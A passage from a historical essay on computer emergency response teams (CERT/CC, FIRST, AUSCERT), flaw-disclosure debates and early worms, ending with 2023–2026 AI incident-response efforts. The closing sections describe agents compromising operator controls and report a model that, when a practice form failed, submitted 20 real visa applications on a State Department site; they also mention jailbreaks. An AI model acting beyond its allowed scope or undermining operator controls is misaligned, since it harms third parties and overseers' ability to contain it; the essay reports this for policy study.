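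Much of the work did not need an elite programmer. The staff answered phones and email around the clock in shifts. Zajicek took down the details of a problem and passed them to somebody at the SEI with the right technical knowledge, or to one of the outside specialists, who mostly kept normal working hours. If the problem could affect other sites, CERT/CC sent out an advisory describing the flaw or attack and what to do about it. A decade later, CERT/CC's handbook for new teams advised valuing a person's willingness to follow procedures well above technical experience.

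The WANK worm ("Worms Against Nuclear Killers") of October 1989 is a good early example. It spread through Digital Equipment Corporation computers on DECnet, a type of network separate from the Internet, and replaced their login messages with an anti-nuclear slogan. NASA was about to launch a space probe carrying plutonium. On 16 October, the operators of a NASA science network told CERT/CC about the worm. The next day, CERT/CC published an advisory with an analysis of the worm and instructions for removing it. An engineer at Livermore had written the analysis, and CERT/CC mainly helped by getting it quickly to people who needed it.

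That was a clear improvement on the response to the Morris worm, when an explanation of one attack lay unread at Berkeley for twelve hours. By then several groups could analyse a worm, but they studied WANK separately, which created a new problem. Each group made small errors, and the differences between their accounts made it hard to see that they were all describing the same program. Responders later said they could have acted faster with a way to share information among people they trusted.

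### From one team to FIRST

The Energy Department began setting up a team at Livermore in February 1989 to help its own laboratories and to collect known flaws and fixes. The Defense Communications Agency created another at SRI for its unclassified military network, also after CERT/CC was formed, according to the National Academies Press' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams*. In the summer of 1989, CERT/CC and NIST began holding workshops for people who wanted to start teams. Seventy-nine people registered for the first, from companies such as IBM and AT&T and from the armed forces, the police and research institutions.

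In 1990 eleven teams formed the CERT System. Nine belonged to the American government, and the other two were CERT/CC and a French group from an international physics network. The name suggested a system centred on Pittsburgh, so in 1992 the members changed it to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). An existing member had to nominate each new team, and two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. The new team also had to explain whom it served, how it worked and how others could communicate with it securely.

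FIRST helps its members find one another and gives them some reason to believe that a stranger on the phone belongs to a real team. It has no operations room and can't direct its members. Van Wyk, who organised the first of its smaller technical meetings, thought that people came to trust one another gradually, partly over dinner after the meetings.

Teams abroad often started because of attacks on computers in other countries. In 1991 two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA computers. NASA contacted CERT/CC and the Danish computing centre that ran the network, and the centre worked with CERT/CC and the police to identify the hackers. A team for the Danish research network began that summer. In 1992 hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA subsidised Australia's network connection, so the universities had a strong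 motive to stop the attacks. When the Australian government refused to fund a response team, the universities started one anyway with very little money. The team, later known as AUSCERT, began work on 8 March 1993 (AUSCERT, 2017).

AUSCERT's *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026* (2026) says that AUSCERT is widely recognised as the second such team in the world. By Slayton and Clarke's dates, it wasn't the second, because the Danish and Dutch teams and several American ones came earlier.

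CERT/CC gave many of these teams a lot of help. Danny Smith, a founder of the Australian team, credited its staff with "an enormous amount of assistance". CERT/CC helped them because attacks on American networks were coming from countries where it had nobody to call.

As the number of teams grew, friendships were no longer enough to keep them working together. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, 23 of them commercial. Existing members worried that a company might not cooperate with its competitors, or that its contracts might require it to keep customers' problems secret. These fears seem to have faded as many early responders moved into private firms.

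Distance remained a problem for longer. When the Melissa virus spread by email in March 1999, people called CERT/CC from countries as far apart as Sweden, Qatar and New Zealand, and teams elsewhere republished its advisory. But FIRST needed almost four days to gather reports from its members and describe what was happening worldwide. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who had helped found the German research network's team, recalled that "most of the global map was blank".

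European teams tried to solve this with a central coordinator, EuroCERT, which ran from 1997 to 1999. Some teams found it too top-down and thought it competed with their own work. The teams also disagreed about whether it should handle incidents or just pass on messages, and it closed as its funding ran out. In 2000 they replaced it with Trusted Introducer, a service that lists teams and, for a fee, checks whether they follow good practice. By 2006 it had listed 92 teams and accredited 48 of them. Asian and Pacific teams founded their own group, APCERT, in 2003 and gave it a more active role in emergencies, partly because somebody had to translate.

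Slayton and Clarke conclude that responders set out to replace personal trust with a global system but ended up with a patchwork of regional systems that still relied on people knowing each other. EuroCERT's failure is good evidence for this. It had money and a competent operator but lacked the agreement of the teams it was supposed to coordinate.

### Who should hear about a flaw first?

CERT/CC's hardest decisions were about flaws that nobody had fixed yet. It usually told the manufacturer first and the public later, so that a fix could be ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Critics accused it of keeping flaws secret while manufacturers delayed.

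Break-ins in November and December 1988 illustrate both sides of the argument. In October, Berkeley had published a repair for a hole in FTPD, a program for transferring files between sites, but other manufacturers had not released theirs. A published repair also shows intruders where to look. Intruders used the hole to get into computers at Livermore and the MITRE Corporation, and created extra accounts so that they could return after somebody closed it. MITRE had repaired many of its machines but missed the one they entered. Livermore had repaired the computers that used Berkeley's software but had to wait for the manufacturer's repair for the others. CERT/CC's first advisory, in December 1988, was about this hole.

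The argument for coordination is that Berkeley's repair protected its own customers but left everyone else less secure. If all the manufacturers had published their repairs on the same day, intruders would have had less to exploit. But the other manufacturers apparently did nothing for weeks after Berkeley made the problem public, and a private letter from the response team in Pittsburgh seems unlikely to have moved them any faster. They did have some excuse, as one large manufacturer told the GAO that sending a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. Most companies either sent out a repair or waited for the next version of their software, which could take six to nine months.

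CERT/CC's advisories often came late and left out the details that an expert would need to test a system. In November 1993, impatient administrators and programmers gained an alternative in Bugtraq, a public mailing list for the details of security flaws. Supporters of publishing these details, which became known as full disclosure, argued that intruders often knew about a flaw already. They said that administrators who also knew could at least switch off the faulty program, and that manufacturers would have to repair a flaw their customers were reading about.

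CERT/CC replied that most administrators were not experts and most sites could not write their own fixes. It said a working attack program would harm far more people than it would teach anything useful.

In October 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing each flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a repair existed. It could publish earlier if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair required changing a technical standard. It still would not release programs that exploited flaws. CERT/CC accepted the critics' best point, that manufacturers had little reason to hurry without a deadline, but not the view that everyone should learn everything at once. Private notice followed by a fixed deadline has since become common among people who look for flaws.

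Private notice also has a drawback, because some people learn of a danger before everyone else. In 2001 CERT/CC helped found the Internet Security Alliance, whose paying corporate members could get some of its warnings before the public did. In March 2003 someone using the name "hack4life" posted several unpublished CERT/CC reports on a public mailing list. CERT/CC had shared them only with the manufacturers concerned, so the leak probably came from one of the recipients or from someone who had broken into their systems.

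Manufacturers kept working with CERT/CC despite the deadline. Pethia told Communications of the ACM that by the mid-2010s CERT/CC had fast and secure channels to about 800 organisations that developed software. That is good evidence of its standing with them, though it doesn't show how quickly they fixed flaws.

### What the incident counts measure

CERT/CC published the number of incidents that people reported to it each year until 2003.

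| Year | Incidents reported | Year | Incidents reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 6 | 1996 | 2,573 |
| 1989 | 132 | 1997 | 2,134 |
| 1990 | 252 | 1998 | 3,734 |
| 1991 | 406 | 1999 | 9,859 |
| 1992 | 773 | 2000 | 21,756 |
| 1993 | 1,334 | 2001 | 52,658 |
| 1994 | 2,340 | 2002 | 82,094 |
| 1995 | 2,412 | 2003 | 137,529 |

The number of incidents reported to CERT/CC rose about a thousandfold between 1989 and 2003. The Internet grew even faster, from tens of thousands of computers to more than 170 million, so the number of reports per computer fell. The counts also depended on how many people had heard of CERT/CC and bothered to report. A single incident could be a break-in at one site or a worm at thousands of sites, so a year with one devastating attack might have a low count.

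CERT/CC stopped publishing the counts for a similar reason. Attackers had begun to use automated tools that tried to break into every computer they could find, and CERT/CC concluded that the number of reports was no longer a good measure of the scale or effect of attacks.

The yearly counts of reports received add up to 319,992 over all sixteen years. In 2010 Carnegie Mellon claimed that CERT had "successfully thwarted more than 320,000 incidents". The two numbers are so close that someone at the university seems to have counted every report as a success. Nobody knows how many incidents CERT/CC stopped or shortened. Finding out would require data on how long similar attacks lasted at sites that did and did not get its help, which the yearly totals don't include.

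### The worms of 2001 to 2003

Several large worms in these years tested the model harder, and CERT/CC had warned about the flaws they used. Code Red infected some 359,000 computers in less than fourteen hours on 19 July 2001 through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, and CERT/CC had published an advisory the day after the patch. In January 2003 the Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software through a flaw that Microsoft and CERT/CC had both publicised six months earlier. In August 2003 Blaster used a flaw in Windows less than four weeks after the patch and advisory came out.

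The advisories failed because too few people acted on them, not because they lacked information. In 1989 administrators had given the GAO a list of reasons for leaving known holes open, and most would still have applied in 2003. Many looked after computers alongside other work. Some feared that a new version would introduce new errors, and others had no maintenance contract and would have had to pay for it. Some sites did not know who their system managers were. CERT/CC had no way to make anyone install a patch, however clear its advisories were.

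Even with better compliance, Slammer would have spread too fast for a response team to stop it. It reached about nine-tenths of the vulnerable computers on the Internet within ten minutes, whereas the people who fought the Morris worm had a night to phone one another. A response team can hardly confirm the first report in ten minutes, so it can help against a worm this fast only beforehand, by getting flaws repaired, or afterwards, by helping people clean up. This is partly why CERT/CC put more and more of its effort into prevention.

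### Government money and trust

CERT/CC was based at a university, but the Defense Department paid for it. When DARPA first announced CERT/CC, it said the team's responses would follow DARPA's policies, and it listed investigative agencies among the contacts. This gave universities, and especially foreign governments, reason to wonder who else would hear about a break-in they reported.

Scherlis recalled that the founders wanted a place where institutions could safely share information that they did not want to make public. CERT/CC's policy was to keep a site's identity confidential unless the site agreed to release it. The founders also expected there to be many teams, because Scherlis thought nobody would trust a single one enough. Kossakowski and CERT/CC's Moira West-Brown similarly wrote in 1999 that no one organisation was likely to win the trust of every nation.

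The evidence suggests that American funding limited CERT/CC's role but did little damage to cooperation. Foreign teams dropped the "CERT System" name and built their own regional groups, but they kept asking CERT/CC for advice. Japan and Korea modelled their national teams on it in 1996. European teams also had practical reasons to look elsewhere, such as the time difference and the price of CERT/CC's training materials.

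The most serious damage to its reputation came much later, over research on Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. In 2014 two CERT researchers at the SEI planned a conference talk on how to identify Tor users, then cancelled it. The Tor Project discovered that someone had been attacking its live network in this way for about five months, and it later accused the FBI of paying Carnegie Mellon for the results. In a criminal case in Seattle in 2016, a federal judge wrote that the SEI had identified the defendant's Internet address during Tor research funded by the Defense Department. The police had then obtained the address by subpoena. The university denied being paid for complying.

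A subpoena could reach any American institution that held such data, so what happened did not strictly depend on government funding. But the researchers had collected information about people without their consent, by exploiting a flaw in a system those people relied on. CERT/CC had spent twenty-five years asking others to report such flaws privately so they could be fixed. Because CERT/CC cannot compel anyone to follow that rule, it was bad for it to be seen breaking the rule itself, even if other staff in the same division were responsible.

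### US-CERT and the model today

In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security created US-CERT, a government operations centre modelled on CERT/CC. It was much closer than CERT/CC to the centre that the Pentagon committee had wanted in 1988. It ran around the clock and at first mainly supported civilian agencies. By the mid-2010s it had about 240 people and a budget of $100 million. Pethia said then that US-CERT and the police did much of the front-line work and that his own staff helped if called. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which dropped the US-CERT name in 2023, now does this work.

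Many national teams of this kind can require companies in regulated industries to report incidents, a power CERT/CC never had. But AUSCERT points out that people may tell a government team less if they see it as an arm of state surveillance or regulation. AUSCERT is funded by its members' subscriptions, so it has an interest in the comparison. It also notes that teams still differ greatly in authority, funding and skill, and have no common standard for governing themselves.

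More than 800 teams belonged to FIRST in 2025, up from 313 about ten years earlier. Membership is voluntary, so the count doesn't include every team in the world. Many members, unlike CERT/CC, are security departments that mainly protect one company. The Australian members, for example, include the software firm Atlassian and the telephone company Telstra. Some teams call themselves computer security incident response teams, or CSIRTs, partly because Carnegie Mellon owns the trademark on "CERT" in the United States and several other places.

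CERT/CC is still part of the SEI, which the Defense Department still sponsors. The wider CERT Division around it now also works on areas such as secure programming, insider threats, digital investigations and training. *A Technical History of the SEI* (Druffel, 2017) gives the coordination center only one of the eight topics in its chapter on security. CERT/CC now mainly coordinates the disclosure of flaws, including, since 2023, those in AI systems. In the mid-2010s the division had 250 people and a budget of $70 million, most of it from the American government. CERT's officials had expected to find another source of funding within three to five years, but none ever replaced the government's money.

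## Why did the two shocks produce such different institutions?

*WarGames* and the Morris worm alarmed the same government five years apart, but the institutions that followed had little in common.

| | After *WarGames*: NSDD-145 | After the Morris worm: CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of shock | A film, and the president's question about it | A real program spreading through a network |
| Harm done | None | Days of lost work, but no files known lost |
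| Groundwork | The 1970 Ware report; the NSA's computer-security centre, open since 1981 | Friendships among programmers; a DARPA-funded institute, open since 1984 |
| Who decided | The president, after a year of argument among departments | A DARPA deputy director and the head of the institute |
| Legal form | A presidential directive | A handshake, backed by an existing contract |
| Powers | Approving standards for federal systems; examining those systems if the agency agreed | Giving advice |
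| Opponents | The CIA during drafting; later database companies, civil-liberties groups and Congress | Nobody on record at the start; later, critics of its secrecy about flaws |
| Lead time | 467 days from question to signature | 12 days from release to agreement, 34 to the first call |
| Fate | Congress removed unclassified civilian systems in 1988; a narrower directive has kept much of the structure since 1990 | Still open, mostly coordinating the disclosure of flaws; a model for many later teams |

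### What the two lead times measure

The 467 days run from 8 June 1983, when by the usual account Reagan asked General Vessey about the film, to 17 September 1984, when Reagan signed the directive. The 12 days run from the worm's release on 2 November 1988 to DARPA's handshake agreement with the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) on 14 November. The two intervals end in different kinds of event, so the ratio of about forty to one doesn't show how much faster the worm worked. The directive made policy for the whole executive branch, while the agreement committed one agency to paying for one small team that didn't yet have any staff.

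A better end point for CERT/CC is its first call, on 6 December. WarGames has no equivalent, because the NSA centre that did most of the directive's technical work had already been running for two years when Reagan saw the film. Another measure is how long officials took to put a proposal on paper. Scherlis and Squires at DARPA took six days. An interagency group met to look at the NSA's draft 82 days after Reagan's question. The response to the worm was faster on this measure too, but by weeks rather than by more than a year.

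### Focusing events and policy windows

Most of political scientists' standard vocabulary for shocks like these comes from a 1984 book by John Kingdon. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, Kingdon pictured policymaking as three separate streams: problems that officials worry about, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as changes of government or public mood. A policy window is an opportunity, often brief, to bring the three together. A proposal can therefore wait years for a problem that makes people want it, as Ware's did.

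A focusing event draws sudden attention to a problem. Kingdon included disasters, but also symbols that catch on and the personal experiences of policymakers, so Reagan's viewing of *WarGames* would count. Birkland (2018) thinks this is too broad and prefers to keep the term for a sudden, unpredictable event that "bowls over everything on the agenda". The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* similarly describes these events as sudden, rare and harmful, and adds that they can reveal possible future harms as well as present ones. By these narrower definitions the worm was a focusing event and the film was not, since it harmed nobody and a studio had scheduled its release. The break-ins by the 414s, which became public the summer the film came out, come closer to meeting these definitions than the film does.

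In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that groups often try to widen or contain an issue after such an event. This fairly describes the drafting of NSDD-145, in which the NSA added computers to the draft and the CIA removed them.

At least four things could explain why the worm quickly led to a modest body while the film slowly led to an ambitious one. Officials may act faster after real harm than after imagined harm. A shock may produce an institution only where experts have a proposal ready. One sponsor with money may act faster than many agencies that must agree. A body that asks for help may meet less resistance than one that claims authority.

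### Did real harm move officials faster?

Research in other fields gives some support for the first idea. *After Disaster*, by Birkland, compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland credits public outrage at the visible damage from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill off Alaska with ending fourteen years of deadlock over oil-spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less tangible effects and led to less concrete results, though people were already sharply divided over nuclear power.

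But an earlier case from computer security counts against the simple version of this explanation. In August 1986 the accounting program at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California failed to balance because somebody had added an account without a billing address. Staff found that an intruder had full control of the machine, and decided to let him carry on while they watched. Clifford Stoll, the astronomer there who led the hunt, recounted in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988) that they connected printers to the incoming lines and recorded nearly every keystroke.

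Over ten months the intruder tried about 450 computers, many of them military, and got into more than 30. He searched for words such as "nuclear" and "norad", and found abstracts of Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe. His connections were too short for telephone technicians to trace, so Stoll's group wrote fake files about the Strategic Defense Initiative, and he spent more than an hour reading them. The trail led to Markus Hess, a hacker in Hanover, West Germany, who was selling material to the KGB.

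These intrusions were arguably more serious than the worm. Before anyone detected him, the intruder had entered a computer that was controlling a medical experiment, and Stoll thought a patient might have been badly hurt. Yet the intrusions do not seem to have led to any new body. The police took little interest until someone could put a figure on the losses. Most of the organisations Stoll approached agreed that the break-ins were serious, but none had clear responsibility, and a common answer was "not our bailiwick". The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer Caper Culprit Caught*, a review of Stoll's 1989 book about the case, also notes that he could not interest the American security authorities.

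One reason may be that hardly anybody could see the harm. Stoll's group kept quiet because the intruder read other people's mail for signs that he had been noticed. Of the sites he tried to enter, only five contacted Stoll's laboratory about it. The public learned the full story in the spring of 1988, more than eighteen months after the intrusion began. But even publicity may not be enough to produce an institution. In September 1987 the *New York Times* reported that West German hobbyists had been getting into NASA's computers. Stoll puts the number of break-ins at about 130, yet no response team seems to have followed them before the worm.

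The worm, by contrast, stopped work at dozens of sites in one night, including one that belonged to DARPA, the future sponsor. According to Scherlis and Squires, it got into the network of one DARPA office, presumably their own, around midnight. The machines were back on the network within 18 hours. Perhaps officials respond quickly to harm that interrupts people who can pay for a remedy. That would explain why they responded quickly to the worm but not to Stoll's intruder. An institution did not require real harm, though, since NSDD-145 came without it.

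### Was a plan ready?

Readiness does not explain why the Morris worm produced results sooner than WarGames. By 1983 specialists had been thinking about the problem shown in the film for more than thirteen years, and the NSA had a centre devoted to it. Much less had been written about an emergency team by November 1988.

Readiness is better at explaining what kind of institution each shock produced. Reagan's question went to officials who worked on communications security, and they produced a policy that extended it to computers. Scherlis and Squires worked for an agency that funded research. They had just spent three days helping programmers exchange fixes and proposed a permanent way to do that.

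Stoll had already called in his article for a "central clearinghouse" that would receive reports of problems, judge how important they were and send out solutions that people could trust. Six months later he attended the meeting about the worm on 8 November, where the participants put a very similar centre at the top of their recommendations. In another recommendation, on training, they mentioned the German case. According to the National Computer Security Center's record, some operators had refused to believe that anyone had broken into their systems.

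The earlier intrusions may have contributed to a new institution by adding to the proposals available when the worm arrived. It's hard to know how much they contributed, since anyone who had spent that week telephoning strangers for a fix could have thought of a clearinghouse without Stoll's help.

### One sponsor or many departments?

Within one fortnight, the worm led to plans for CERT/CC, which needed only DARPA and the SEI, and for the national coordination centre, which needed the NSA, NIST and several departments. Comparing these two plans is more informative than comparing either with NSDD-145.

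On 14 November, the day of the handshake, Lawrence Castro of the National Computer Security Center told participants in the previous week's meeting that his centre and NIST were preparing a detailed plan for all eleven recommendations. A Pentagon committee met the same day and also backed a national centre. According to the committee's paperwork, in the files of the Department of Defense, this required Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, to sign letters to the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and the Office of Personnel Management, plus a memorandum to the NSA, DARPA and the Defense Communications Agency, before the department would release a statement to the press. On 12 December, six days after CERT/CC took its first call, his deputy's office was still asking for somebody to review the draft.

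In a letter to the Commerce Department dated 20 December, Carlucci asked that the two departments "move rapidly". There is no sign that they ever opened the centre they had in mind.

Nobody seems to have opposed it. It came from the same shock as CERT/CC and drew on the same experts. Like CERT/CC, it would have taken reports and coordinated fixes without the power to compel anyone. The most obvious difference is the number of people who had to act. This makes having a single sponsor the best supported of the four explanations, at least for the difference in speed.

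However, the change of administration could also have stopped the national centre. The meeting on 8 November fell on the day of a presidential election, and both Carlucci and William Verity, the Secretary of Commerce, left office in January 1989. CERT/CC could have contributed too, because it was already taking calls by then, which made a national centre less urgent.

A single sponsor can create an institution without a shock. The Deputy Secretary of Defense created the NSA's computer-security centre by his own order in 1981, but that was eleven years after Ware's task force had asked for something like it.

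### Why the NSA did not host the team

By November 1988 the NSA also had money, staff and a four-year-old presidential mandate under NSDD-145, so it might seem the natural choice to lead the response to the worm.

The officials who drafted the directive had designed its institutions for slower work. The interagency committee wrote policies and reported once a year, while the National Computer Security Center rated products. Machines with higher ratings might not have stopped the worm. Scherlis and Squires thought that a similar program could probably spread even between very highly rated machines through errors in programs outside the operating system's protected core, such as the mail program. High ratings would still have been useful, because such a program could not have damaged protected data.

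The centre also heard about the worm late. According to the chronology that participants compiled on 8 November, Stoll, who had moved to Harvard, telephoned the centre at about 6:45 on Thursday morning. It asked Livermore for a copy of the worm at about 10:30, more than twelve hours after the first sites noticed trouble. The Defense Communications Agency, which monitored the ARPANET and MILNET, had not spotted the worm on its own. Its staff told the National Computer Security Center's meeting that the traffic had looked routine.

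Even a quicker response would have left the NSA with a legal problem, because the Computer Security Act had given NIST the lead on unclassified civilian systems ten months before the worm. The agency would also have had difficulty winning the trust of university programmers, whom its computer security centre had already annoyed by pressing Purdue to delete a listing of the worm's code.

The centre did hold the meeting within six days and set aside a bulletin board on its Dockmaster computer for reports of infections. Its director, Patrick Gallagher, sat on the Pentagon committee that wanted the SEI's team to be the model for the national centre. So these papers don't show anyone rejecting the NSA as a host. It seems more likely that DARPA could start alone, while the NSA needed a partner for unclassified systems.

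### Asking for help and claiming authority

CERT/CC took no authority away from anyone, whereas NSDD-145 gave the NSA a say in other agencies' computers, standards and security budgets. The CIA resisted the directive for months before Reagan signed it, and Congress resisted it for years afterwards.

But a body that claims power over other people's machines needs either their agreement or somebody who can overrule them, so a claim to authority tends to bring more agencies into the decision. Comparing the film and the worm therefore cannot show whether the institutions differed because of the authority claimed, the number of agencies involved, or the difference between real and imagined harm. The worm did real harm, and the response had one willing sponsor and produced a body without powers. The film's harm was imagined, and the response involved several agencies and produced a body with powers.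 The stalled national centre is slight evidence that having many partners can cause delay even when nobody claims authority.

In the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver 97, NSA staff attacked the Defense Department's networks with permission from its senior officials. According to Hack Curio's *They Now Know That The Horse Is Out Of The Barn*, they prepared for months without telling most of the department, began on 9 June and finished four days later. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) says they played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces, using ordinary equipment and tools from the Internet. They only simulated attacks on civilian infrastructure, but they did break into military networks, where they seriously degraded command and control. One attacker later said they had used only about 30 per cent of what they had.

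It was a rehearsal, so no enemy gained anything. In that sense it resembled *WarGames*, but the attackers had shown on the department's own machines that the break-in would work. They had also exposed confusion over who had the authority to respond. Martelle cites memos by a Marine general, who observed that the defenders had trouble telling ordinary crime from a directed attack, and so could not decide whether to leave the response to the armed forces or the police.

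In December 1998 the department created the Joint Task Force – Computer Network Defense, an ancestor of today's US Cyber Command. Martelle writes that the exercise led directly to the task force, and John Campbell, its first commander, said in Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999) that it grew out of the exercise.

But a real attack came in between. From 1 to 26 February 1998, somebody broke into the department's computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in a briefing on the episode, code-named Solar Sunrise, that the pattern suggested preparation for a coordinated attack. Investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Hack Curio credits this and other real hacks with persuading officials whom the exercise had not convinced. That seems plausible, because eight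 months had passed since the exercise without a task force. So Eligible Receiver does not show that a harmless shock is enough by itself.

Some of the groundwork was also in place before the exercise. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the DSB Task Force on Information Warfare (Defense)*, finished in late 1996, had recommended more than 50 actions. The department was already planning a scale of alert levels for its networks, called INFOCON, and the exercise sped up that planning.

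Even so, the task force took ten months to set up after Solar Sunrise. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) describes the disagreements. The armed services' operations deputies wanted to expand an existing centre in San Antonio, while the Joint Chiefs preferred to put the task force near Washington, beside the agency that ran the department's networks. Officials also disagreed about how to include criminal investigators. The Navy objected that the task force would automatically gain authority over the systems of any unit that reached a certain INFOCON level, which could interfere with the unit's other work. It also objected to a draft charter that gave both top jobs to Air Force officers.

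In this case one department could both decide and pay, its experts had already made recommendations, and a real attack had happened. The remaining dispute was largely over who would control what. This is some evidence that claims to authority cause delay by themselves. It isn't strong evidence, because the armed services often behave like separate agencies, and nobody was setting up a purely advisory body at the same time for comparison. The task force also eventually got its authority and kept growing. It changed name and command several times before the department merged it into Cyber Command in 2010.

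### How far a handful of cases can go

This comparison includes the film and the worm because institutions followed them, so it cannot show how often such shocks lead to institutions. A proper test would start with a list of alarming computer failures and count how many led to new institutions.

The intrusions Stoll investigated and the NASA break-ins are a partial correction, but people remember Stoll's case largely because he wrote a popular book about it. Other shocks probably left little trace. For example, the virus hoax of May 1988 seems to have created no new body at the time, although Scherlis and Squires cited it six months later to argue for their own.

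The cases also influenced one another. The dispute over NSDD-145 contributed to the law that limited the NSA's role in 1988. Some CERT/CC staff later took its methods to the Pentagon. Kenneth van Wyk, for instance, left after four years to help start the Defense Department's own response team, according to Slayton and Clarke. By the time of Eligible Receiver, the department was drawing on experience it had helped fund after the worm.

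Each time a new institution followed a shock, the Defense Department could pay for much of the work with money it already had. The closest example here of a shock without a sponsor is Stoll's case, in which he spent a year calling agencies that would not take charge.

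## Which AI incident-response bodies exist or are proposed, and what do they take from these precedents?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, and a near miss is one in which it almost does. By December 2026, governments, companies and researchers had produced many laws, drafts and forms for reporting such events, but much less to help people respond while one was happening.

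CERT/CC's staff took incident reports and also responded to them by finding experts, arranging repairs and sending out warnings. A register only collects reports so that people can look for patterns later. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, made a similar distinction in slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). It defined a report as a formal notice to a government authority and treated response as a separate activity. It also distinguished both from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.

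### Carnegie Mellon's AI team

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which still runs CERT/CC, announced an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in November 2023. The team would analyse and respond to flaws in AI systems and attacks on them, drawing on experts from across the university. The university's announcement, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, presented CERT/CC's work since 1988 as the SEI's main qualification. The SEI asked people to report AI flaws through the web form CERT/CC already used for other software.

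AISIRT started much as CERT/CC did, inside an existing institute with an existing sponsor, but no particular accident seems to have prompted it. The university cited the rapid spread of AI and an executive order on AI safety that President Biden had just signed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the SEI kept its military sponsor. In the SEI presentation *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) credits funding from the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself.

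It has not become the single point of contact that everyone uses. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, from July 2026, Lauren McIlvenny of the SEI said that many AI flaws had probably gone unreported because no formal reporting structure existed. People who reported a flaw often told only one vendor and did not check whether other companies' systems had the same weakness.

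McIlvenny advises FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can fill in a form to produce a standard, machine-readable report of an AI flaw or incident. Its developers explained why it was needed in MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They wrote that even experienced researchers often didn't know where to report a flaw, and few members of the public had heard of coordinators such as CERT. Different organisations asked for different information, and reporting a flaw to one AI developer didn't inform the others. Many people posted their jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) on social media instead.

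That result is disappointing nearly three years after AISIRT's launch. It may be due more to the number of organizations competing to receive incident reports than to the team's work, since CERT/CC had almost no rivals for that job in 1988.

### What the White House asked of NIST

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked agencies and companies to add AI to their existing incident response. It did not ask for a new response team. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the part of the plan that gives NIST, the civilian standards institute, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation the task of working with industry so that standards, response plans and response teams' technical equipment take account of AI. The plan's example of such equipment is the "fly-away kit", which a team carries to the site of an incident.

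Raunak and Cihon presented their slides at a NIST workshop that drew more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026. They proposed two categories of incident. In the first, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing a model or corrupting its training data. In the second, an AI system causes harm because someone misuses it or it malfunctions. Their examples of the second ranged from an AI system helping with a biological weapon to a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

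NIST already had guidance that fitted the first category fairly well. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traced NIST's incident-response guides back to 1991, three years after the Morris worm. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST now plans to update the current guide, with one part on attacks against AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It also plans a community of interest in which organisations can compare experiences and rehearse incidents. Participants at the workshop wanted common report formats and, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, contracts that specify which vendor must notify whom. People fighting the Morris worm were confused in much the same way about who was responsible.

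The first finished product came on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. These agents are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

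The practices centre on what the agencies call a "super intelligence control incident". (The Trump administration has told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) As Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, an agent must take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator used to limit the task or keep people in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause. A near miss falls short of such an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

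Anthropic, an AI developer, had recently disclosed a good example. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Nobody had broken into its computers, so an ordinary cybersecurity team might not have considered this an incident.

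Under the practices, developers should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and their own responders should reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen the controls before restarting. Developers can report incidents and near misses to the three agencies, but the agencies have not promised to send a team to help.

NSA (2026) announced that its Super Intelligence Security Center had helped write the practices. The arrangement is similar to the one Congress chose in the Computer Security Act of 1987, with NIST writing guidance and the NSA lending its expertise. However, the new guidance is for private developers, whereas the act concerned federal systems.

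### A task force without a statute

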